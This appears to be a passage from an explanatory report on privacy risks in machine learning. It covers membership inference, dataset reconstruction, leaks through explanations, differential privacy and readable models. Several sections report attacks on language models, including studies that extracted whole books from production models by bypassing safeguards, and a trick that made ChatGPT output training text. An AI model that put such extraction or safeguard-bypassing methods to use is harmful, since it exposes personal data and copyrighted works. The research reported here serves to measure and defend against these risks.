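A large Λ is evidence that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the bank's model is 99.3% confident about the beekeeper, so φ = 5. In comparison models, φ averages 4 if they were trained on her record and 2 if they weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Λ is then e⁴ ≈ 55. For an ordinary borrower, the averages might be 4.1 and 4.0, because the other records already predict her case well. The same 99.3% confidence then gives a Λ of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence of whether her record was in the training data.

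### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by how many members of the training set it identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else with one that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people, while the second is practically useless.

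By this standard, the likelihood-ratio test did much better than the simple attack. These are the shares of members that each identified when 0.1% of non-members triggered a false alarm:

| Training data | Simple attack | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 0.1% | 1.4% |

An attack with a hit rate of around 10% can still be harmful if it raises few false alarms. If an attacker tests 1,000 members of the training set and 1,000 non-members, a 10% hit rate with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces 100 correct accusations and one false one, so about 99% of the accusations are correct.

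As with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, this reliability falls when the targets are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, only 9% of the candidates the same attack flags are members. The attacker could require stronger evidence before flagging a candidate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the test still identified 2.2% of members in the ten-class data. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, that would give 22 correct flags and about ten false ones per million candidates.

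Keeping the parameters secret does little to prevent this attack, which uses only the model's outputs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says such attacks work nearly as well as those with full access to the model, because the model's error on a record is the strongest single clue to whether it was in the training data. The attacker still needs data similar to the training data and enough computing power to train the comparison models. Carlini and colleagues could train one of their smaller image models in six minutes, but training even one large language model is too expensive for most researchers.

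### Strong attacks on language models

Researchers had therefore mostly tried attacks on language models that needed less compute, and several reported an AUC of about 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why others came to doubt those results. The studies had used text from before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members. An attack could therefore succeed by detecting newer text, much as the pneumonia detector had succeeded by detecting which hospital an X-ray came from. When members and non-members come from the same source, these attacks often do barely better than guessing.

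Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out whether the attacks were too weak or the task too hard. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text and used the likelihood-ratio test with 128 comparison models. In normal training, where a model sees each text once and larger models get more data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553.

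Even the attack's most confident guesses were not very reliable. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, while random guessing would have gotten about 500 right. For many texts, the attack's answer could change if the training data were put in a different random order.

In these experiments, repeating the training data also increased the risk. Halving the data and training a model on it twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. In another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data stayed the same, but not consistently when it grew with the model. Texts that were longer or came late in training also tended to be more exposed.

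Morris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their estimates of capacity. They predict that developers train most modern language models on too much data for anyone to infer reliably whether the average text was included. But this prediction is of little use for judging the risk to rare texts, and privacy depends on the worst cases. It is also less reassuring for a bank that trains a small model on its own customers' records with many passes through the data, because those conditions are closer to the ones in which the attacks worked.

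### Rebuilding the records behind a forest

Other attacks recover information the attacker doesn't already have. An early example is model inversion, which Fredrikson and colleagues developed in 2014 and 2015. Their 2015 version uses the confidence scores a model gives with its answers. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as reconstructing part of one person's record from public information about that person. Carlini and colleagues say that model inversion recovers what a group of examples has in common, not an individual example. Such an attack might therefore reveal something about a person who was never in the training data.

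Ferry and colleagues tried to recover every training record from random forests. In scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, each point in a tree stores how many training examples of each class passed through it. Suppose the data contain three borrowers who defaulted. If one tree shows that all three earned less than £30,000 and another shows that all three had missed a payment, then both facts must be true of each borrower. If only two had missed a payment, the counts don't show which two, but other trees may narrow down the possibilities.

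Finding a table that fits all the counts is NP-hard, so Ferry and colleagues used a solver, as other researchers do to find minimal reasons for a forest's decisions. They tested it on criminal records, census data and credit-card defaults, training each forest on the records of 100 people with 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes. When every tree used all 100 records and could grow to any depth, the solver recovered the entire table without error from the largest forests. For forests of 100 trees, recovery took about 100 to 200 seconds on average.

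Each tree is usually trained on a random sample in which some people appear several times and others not at all. This gave some protection, because the solver had to infer how often each person appeared in each tree's data, but it still recovered most of the data. Shallower trees and smaller forests also revealed less.

The attack only works if the attacker has the complete forest with its counts and knows which values each attribute can take. Ferry and colleagues also reconstructed much larger datasets with very few errors, but the time needed grew, at worst, roughly with the square of the number of records. At that rate, if reconstructing a table of 100 borrowers takes 165 seconds, reconstructing one of 100,000 would take about five years. The researchers warn that solvers keep improving.

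Ferry and colleagues leave other kinds of ensemble to future work, so their result doesn't automatically apply to gradient-boosted ones. A boosted tree's leaves contain average residuals instead of counts of people, but these can also reveal a record if a leaf is small enough. In the earlier example with four borrowers, a first tree that used both income and missed payments would have one borrower in each leaf, with outputs of −40, 0, +8 and +32. Adding these to the starting forecast of 60 gives exactly what each borrower repaid (20%, 60%, 68% and 92%). Boosting therefore doesn't protect records by design, but a leaf usually averages over many borrowers, so the example doesn't show how much an attacker could recover from a realistic ensemble. Membership inference needs only a model's outputs, so in principle it can also work on boosted ensembles.

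### Whole books from a language model

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text or records it was trained on. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple trick to get an early version of ChatGPT to output training text. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text the model had probably been trained on.

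Extracting a text from a model can be much harder than identifying it as part of the model's training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified, but none had a meaningful probability of being extracted. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

Books that appear many times in the training data can be very different. Morris and colleagues object that people can coerce a language model into producing almost any text, so an output alone doesn't prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model only the 50 tokens before a passage and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

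P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here each p is the probability of the correct next token. If every token had a probability of 50%, P would be less than one in a quadrillion. At 90%, P would be 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if P is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeat the calculation roughly every ten characters through a book to find which parts the model has memorised.

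Researchers tested 14 models with public parameters to see whether they had memorised any of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised some books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

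Commercial systems have safeguards that are supposed to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Cost of generating the text |
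|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and they failed with every model.

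The table can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one and report single runs. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so the results aren't typical of books in general. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025, and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, to which these figures may not apply.

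### Is a model a copy of its training data?

A German court had to decide whether text memorised by a model is legally a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. OpenAI argued that its models contain statistical patterns and not specific texts, and that users are responsible for the output they prompt.

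On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. The court found that simple questions about a song could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics. It also held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics in their parameters, even if only as probabilities. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were, which nobody could have done by reading the parameters. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. The court rejected OpenAI's defense based on an EU exception for text and data mining, finding that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies. It dismissed GEMA's claims about the authors' moral rights.

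OpenAI has appealed. It says the ruling misunderstands how the models work, because they don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *Rechtsstreit*, 2026). The same court has also ruled against Suno, an AI music company, and ordered it to pay damages, as Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the work. It adds that a British court, in a case between Getty and Stability AI, had taken the opposite view of whether a model is a copy.

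OpenAI's description of its models and the court's conclusion can both be right. A model that assigns a probability near 100% to each next word of a song has learned a statistical pattern, and that pattern is enough to reproduce the lyrics. For most texts the probabilities are far lower, so each work has to be tested separately to find out whether the model contains a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore criticise both the authors who call models giant copying machines and the companies that say models contain no particular works.

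### How much of this concerns personal data?

Copyright and privacy protect different things. *Harry Potter* is already public, so its author's complaint is about unauthorised copying, whereas revealing a phone number can do harm even though it has no copyright. Tests designed for one may miss violations of the other. Ahmed and colleagues ignore matches shorter than 100 words, so a model could reveal a patient's name and diagnosis without affecting their scores.

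The book experiments and the Munich rulings concern copyrighted works. Carlini and colleagues measured membership inference on ordinary photographs and Wikipedia text, and Hayes and colleagues on web pages, so neither study shows how often an attacker could learn a private fact. The 2021 attack on GPT-2 is direct evidence that a language model can reproduce personal details. Ferry and colleagues used real personal records, but the tables were small and they had full access to the model. These results don't support a general estimate of how much personal data someone could extract from a current language model. A bestseller's text probably appears in the training data many times, while a customer's letter may appear only once, so the 95.8% figure for *Harry Potter* can't be used to estimate the risk for the letter.

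European privacy law nevertheless requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or obtain their data by querying it, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

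A developer can try known attacks and report that they failed, but a stronger attack may appear later. Carlini and colleagues' test identified about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates, and they warn that some methods previously thought private may not be. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change what training produces, and this guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks are known.

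## Do transparency and privacy conflict?

An explanation gives a membership inference attack more outputs to work with. A bank that tells an applicant her score reveals one number that depends on the trained model. If it also gives her an attribution for each of 20 input variables, it reveals 20 more, and an attacker can search all of them for traces of the training data.

### Flat slopes around training records

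Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how much the plain gradient reveals. Their attack needs only its variance:

Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

Here φᵢ is the slope for input variable i and μ is the average slope. The attacker classifies a record as training data if the variance is below a threshold, which he can choose by training similar models.

The attack works because training pushes the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, away from the training examples. Small changes to those examples then barely affect the output, so the output's slope with respect to each variable is close to zero. New records more often lie near the boundary, where the slopes are steeper. Suppose a model converts a weighted sum into a probability p through an S-shaped logistic curve. Each slope is then the variable's weight times p(1 − p), which is 0.0099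 times the weight at 99% confidence and 0.16 times the weight at 80%. The slopes for a record at 80% confidence are therefore about 16 times as steep as for one at 99%, and their variance is about 260 times as large.

The attack succeeded on records of shoppers (600 variables) and Texas hospital patients (6,170 variables). It did no better than guessing on census records and another hospital dataset, which had far fewer variables. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, a sign of heavy memorisation, while the census model scored 85% on both. The attack also failed on photographs, because the variance differs so much between images. In artificial data with up to about 100 variables, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between slopes and membership, so a bank with 20 variables may face little risk from this attack.

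An explanation may also tell an attacker nothing new. When the attacker already knew the model's error on a record, the researchers found no evidence that the gradient revealed anything more. The gradient matters most when a company hides its model's confidence but still publishes explanations. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) strengthens the attack for this case by applying a likelihood-ratio test to the variances.

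Other explanations contain training records. A method that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017 explains a prediction by listing the training examples that influenced it most. A bank using it might show a refused applicant the files of past borrowers who defaulted. Shokri and colleagues found that when a model makes a prediction about a training record, the explanation often lists that same record, which confirms that it was in the training set. With carefully chosen queries, they could reconstruct almost the entire set when the data had many variables. Unusual records influence more predictions, so members of minorities were at high risk of exposure.

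### Which methods leak most?

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and declined to rank the explanation methods. They conclude that "no explanation family is uniformly unsafe", because the risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and the attacker's goal and prior knowledge. For example, one attack uses the distance between a record and its counterfactual. On a home-equity loan dataset, it identified 5.1% of the training set's members at a 1% false-alarm rate, but in several other settings it was close to guessing. Half the studies concern copying the model, which threatens a company's secrets more than anyone's privacy.

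Some attacks recover the data of the person who asked for the explanation, whether or not she was in the training data. The scorecard applicant's SHAP credits were +2 for income, −6 for time at her address and −12 for missed payments. Anyone who knows the point values and the average applicant can reverse the calculation:

income = £36,000 + 2 × £2,000 = £40,000

years at address = 6 − 6/3 = 4

missed payments = 0.2 + 12/15 = 1

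For more complex models, Luo and colleagues trained a program to estimate a person's data from the SHAP values. They trained it on records they had submitted themselves and the SHAP values that came back. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A bank should therefore protect a SHAP report as carefully as the application itself.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, measured membership leaks from 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. They then "hardened" each method, either by tuning its settings or by clipping extreme credits, deleting weak ones and adding noise. These are some of the shares of members that their attack identified at a 0.1% false-alarm rate:

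| Method | Photographs, before | Photographs, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 43.5% | 15.9% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues call gradient-based methods the most vulnerable, but Anchors, which looks for a few input values that nearly determine the prediction, had the highest rate on two of the three datasets. The ranking of methods also changes between datasets. SmoothGrad had completely resisted Shokri and colleagues' attacks, so a method that looks safe may only have faced a weak attack.

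The rates before hardening are close to a worst case, because the attacker already had some of the model's training images and the researchers reported the best of 20 attempts. A more standard version of the attack identified at most 0.52% of members for any of the seven methods they tried. When they gave the attacker photographs that did not overlap with the training data, the rate for LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, but the rate for SHAP barely changed.

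The results after hardening also call for caution, because the researchers tuned the defences against their own attack and offer no guarantee against others. They report an average loss of usefulness of no more than 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that returned the same map for every image would explain nothing, yet it would score perfectly on this measure and leak no information.

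### A limit on every attack

A training process M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

Suppose D contains the 93-year-old beekeeper's record and D′ does not. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that her record was in the data. The left side is then his hit rate, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is his false-alarm rate. If ε = 2, δ is negligible and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, his hit rate is at most

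e² × 0.1% ≈ 0.74%

On an unprotected model trained on photographs, Carlini and colleagues' test correctly identified 8.4% of members at the same false-alarm rate. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, an attacker who identifies no more members than the 0.74% limit allows would be wrong about more than 99% of the people he flags.

When half the candidates are members, the guarantee at ε = 2 still allows an attacker to be right up to 88% of the time. The guarantee also weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit on the hit rate at 0.1% false alarms exceeds 100% and has no effect. Ben Hmida and colleagues also tested models trained with ε between 8 and 10. Most of the leaks became small, but Anchors still exposed 41.8% of members in the photograph dataset.

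The same guarantee covers an explanation computed only from a differentially private model, because S can include every model whose explanations would expose the beekeeper. An explanation that also uses the training records needs separate protection. The guarantee also does not cover the applicant whose SHAP credits someone has stolen, because the model received her data only after training.

### Clipping and noise

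Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how gradient descent works:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and calculate each one's gradient separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Suppose C is 1, the beekeeper's gradient has length 50 and a typical borrower's has length 0.5. Without clipping, she would affect the update 100 times as much as a typical borrower. Clipping shortens her gradient to length 1, so she affects the update only twice as much, and the noise helps to hide her remaining influence. A pattern that thousands of borrowers share still adds up to much more than the noise, so the model can learn it.

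Differential privacy is easier with a lot of data. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, was trained on batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a similar guarantee, a bank with a few thousand borrowers would have to add far more noise relative to the patterns it wants the model to learn.

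VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If a fact about someone appears in two sequences, ε for the pair doubles to 4, and the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to 55. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. In a test on about a million training samples, the researchers detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but did detect it in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

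### What the protection costs

VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, according to its developers. These are its scores on three standard tests:

| Model | Easy science questions | Choosing how a text continues | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

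The two Gemma models differ in more than privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. The performance gap is largest in trivia, which requires recalling particular facts.

Protecting only the later fine-tuning can also make a model much less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 90.1% to 75.3% at ε = 3. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 recovered less than two percentage points.

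In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) find that a model that learns fewer facts because of privacy protections makes more things up, instead of just saying less. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same subjects. For AI topics that were new to the model, an automated checker found that 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. The checker was imperfect, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims at ε = 16 than after ordinary fine-tuning.

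Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to noise that spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including false ones. The private models often scored better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who checked only perplexity could miss the loss of accuracy. Protecting private data can therefore make unnoticed failures more common.

### Does noise make explanations less faithful?

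Unlike noise in an explanation, noise in training changes the model itself. An explanation can still describe the changed model correctly, but it may be less useful. Oksuz and colleagues cite evidence that private training can reduce the quality of explanations and make counterfactual advice harder to follow.

Adding noise to the explanation itself directly reduces its faithfulness. Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each of the applicant's SHAP credits. Her credit for income is +2, so about a third of the time the bank would tell her that her income had counted against her. An attacker who could request 100 independently noisy copies could average them and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to half a point. The bank could prevent this by always sending her the same noisy copy, but then she couldn't average out its errors either.

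Adding noise to explanations may also fail to stop an attacker from copying the model. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations reduced the copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Does openness help attackers or auditors?

Openness about a model helps both attackers and auditors. *VaultGemma* warns that publishing a model's parameters greatly increases the risk of extraction, because attackers can then examine the whole model. The attack that rebuilt the records behind a random forest also needed the complete forest. However, Cooper and colleagues could calculate how much of each book Llama 3.1 70B had memorised because Meta had published its parameters. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J because its training data are public, so they could select articles that were not in the data.

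Google could publish VaultGemma's parameters without weakening its formal privacy guarantee, which already holds against an attacker who has the finished model. Openness and privacy are compatible in this case, but training with privacy protection makes the model less accurate. Publishing the training records would still expose the people in them.

### Who receives the explanation?

Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025) use a small example in *Beyond Verification* to show that the same reason for a decision can reveal private information to some readers but not others. A university pays a supplement to tutors who are PhD students and have experience or work extra hours. It also pays the supplement to any tutor with a medical condition. Colleagues can see who is a PhD student, who has experience and who gets the supplement, but not who works extra hours or has a medical condition.

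If a tutor who is not a PhD student gets the supplement, colleagues who know the rule can tell that he is ill. If an inexperienced PhD student who works no extra hours gets it only because she is ill, her colleagues can't tell, because a healthy student who worked extra hours would get it too. She would learn nothing new about her health from an accurate explanation, but colleagues who saw it would learn that she is ill. An auditor with full access could check the rule without telling them about her illness.

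Sonna and colleagues assume that the variables are independent, so their method ignores clues such as a tutor's frequent absences. Distinguishing between readers is still useful in practice. A bank can give an applicant her own counterfactual, let a regulator inspect the model, and withhold other borrowers' records. Similarly, the EU court's ruling on credit scores lets a company show what it claims are trade secrets to a regulator or court instead of the customer.

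Restricting access does not prevent every leak. An attacker who can query the model can often construct their own explanations, and a customer's report may be stolen after the bank sends it. Publishing a simple model that imitates a complex one also has risks. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which the simple model leaked more than the original about which records were in the training data. They found few mature studies of attacks through explanations of text or language models, and the evidence from images and tables is little guide to how much a chatbot's written explanation might reveal.

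## Could simpler models or tested reliability replace explanation?

A bank could avoid most of the trouble with explanations by using a model that its staff can read, which leaves nothing to explain afterwards. Alternatively, it could keep an opaque model and rely on evidence that the model's forecasts are usually right, much as patients rely on medicines that nobody fully understands.

### Rudin's case for readable models

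The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain models that they can't. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with a lender's model on 90% of applicants, an applicant can't tell whether she is among the other 10%.

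A simplified copy can also give the same answers as the original while using different variables. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since its scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

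These objections don't apply to a counterfactual, which can be exactly true of one decision. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because a judge often has to weigh facts that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. If they could read the model, they would at least know that it was missing.

Complicated models also invite clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If a clerk mistypes 1% of them, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin sets it against a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

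- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar error rates on the Broward data. COMPAS is a weak basis for comparison because experts designed it by hand. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. Her claim mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Readable models performed just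 as well as black boxes, and one won a prize.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's theoretical argument uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the set of models whose training loss is below a threshold:

R = { f : loss(f) ≤ loss(f\*) + ε }

Here f\* is the best model and ε is the extra loss that the developer will accept.

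Suppose the best deduction for a missed payment is 14.63 points. If any deduction between 12 and 17 keeps the loss within ε, the set of good models includes one with a whole-number deduction, such as 15. If only deductions between 14.61 and 14.65 do, it includes none. Simple models are like these whole numbers. If they are spread evenly enough through the space of possible models, a large region of good models must contain one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the set contains simpler models under assumptions of this kind.

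*Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests gauging the set's size indirectly by running several different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large. The set is plausibly large for loan defaults, because repayment depends on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records, and this noise limits every model. The argument is weaker for photographs, since no collection of short rules about pixels closely approximates most of the functions that recognise a face.

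Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be hard. CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is intractable in general, though CORELS solved the Broward case in under a minute. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that, on 14 datasets, the share of decision trees that were good fell as the permitted depth rose from 1 to 7. This offers some encouragement for using simpler models, but the best tree may still be a deep one.

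A large Rashomon set also has a drawback. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate readable models can show quite different patterns. A bank might choose between a scorecard that penalises short tenancies and an equally accurate one that doesn't. Either scorecard would faithfully show how it reaches its decisions without being good evidence that short tenancies cause defaults.

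### Explainable boosting machines

Three rules are too few for many problems. An explainable boosting machine uses boosted trees that each ask about only one variable, so they reduce to one curve per variable. It can then add grids for pairs of variables that interact:

F(x) = F₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

An applicant can read her points off each curve and grid. Unlike SHAP credits, these points are what the model adds up to calculate her score.

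Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested such models on six datasets. The first three rows below give root mean squared error (lower is better), and the other three give AUC (higher is better).

| Prediction | Linear model | Boosting machine, curves only | Boosting machine, curves and pairs | 15 simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
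| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Survival on the *Titanic* | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| High income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

For diabetes, a linear model is almost as good as any other model in the table. For bicycle rentals, adding terms for pairs of variables halves the error, probably because the busy hours differ between working days and Sundays. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many variables dominate, but remain competitive on small tabular datasets.

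Koike doubts that people can read the more accurate versions, because the curves and grids are jagged. With the default setting of five pairs per variable, the 13 variables in the bicycle data could produce 65 grids. His own model, in the last column, allows only 15 components, each shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. It is easier to check but usually less accurate, so even models that already count as readable tend to lose accuracy when they are made easier to read.

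### What the newest opaque models add

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting quantities. The results for classification were less predictable.

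Tabular foundation models now outperform boosted trees. These models are transformers already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. A bank gives such a model past borrowers' records along with the new application, and the model makes a forecast without further training. It is harder to interpret than an ensemble of trees because each forecast may depend on every record the bank supplied.

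*TabAbax* (2026) reports results from BeyondArena, a leaderboard that compares 41 methods. These are some of the scores on 44 tasks that involve predicting a quantity. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the listed method's, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,498 | 3.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,182 | 9.1% |
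| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,125 | 10.3% |
| Linear models (tuned and combined) | 793 | 24.5% |

The difference between two Elo ratings, as in chess, predicts how often one competitor beats the other. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of the time. Kumo-Tabular's 316-point lead over CatBoost therefore corresponds to about 86%. But wins can be narrow. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher on the intensive-care datasets MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

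These results make it hard to argue that complexity rarely helps with tabular data. Rudin would object that a leaderboard uses fixed datasets, whereas in practice people who can read a model then improve the data. The objection is fair, but few studies measure the improvement, and her grid project is a single case. The leaderboard omits explainable boosting machines, so readers can't tell from it what a bank would lose by choosing one. Opaque models can also help build readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to find the pairs of variables that an additive model should include.

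### Language models with most weights set to zero

Scorecards can't generate text, so a readable alternative for language has to be a different kind of neural network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

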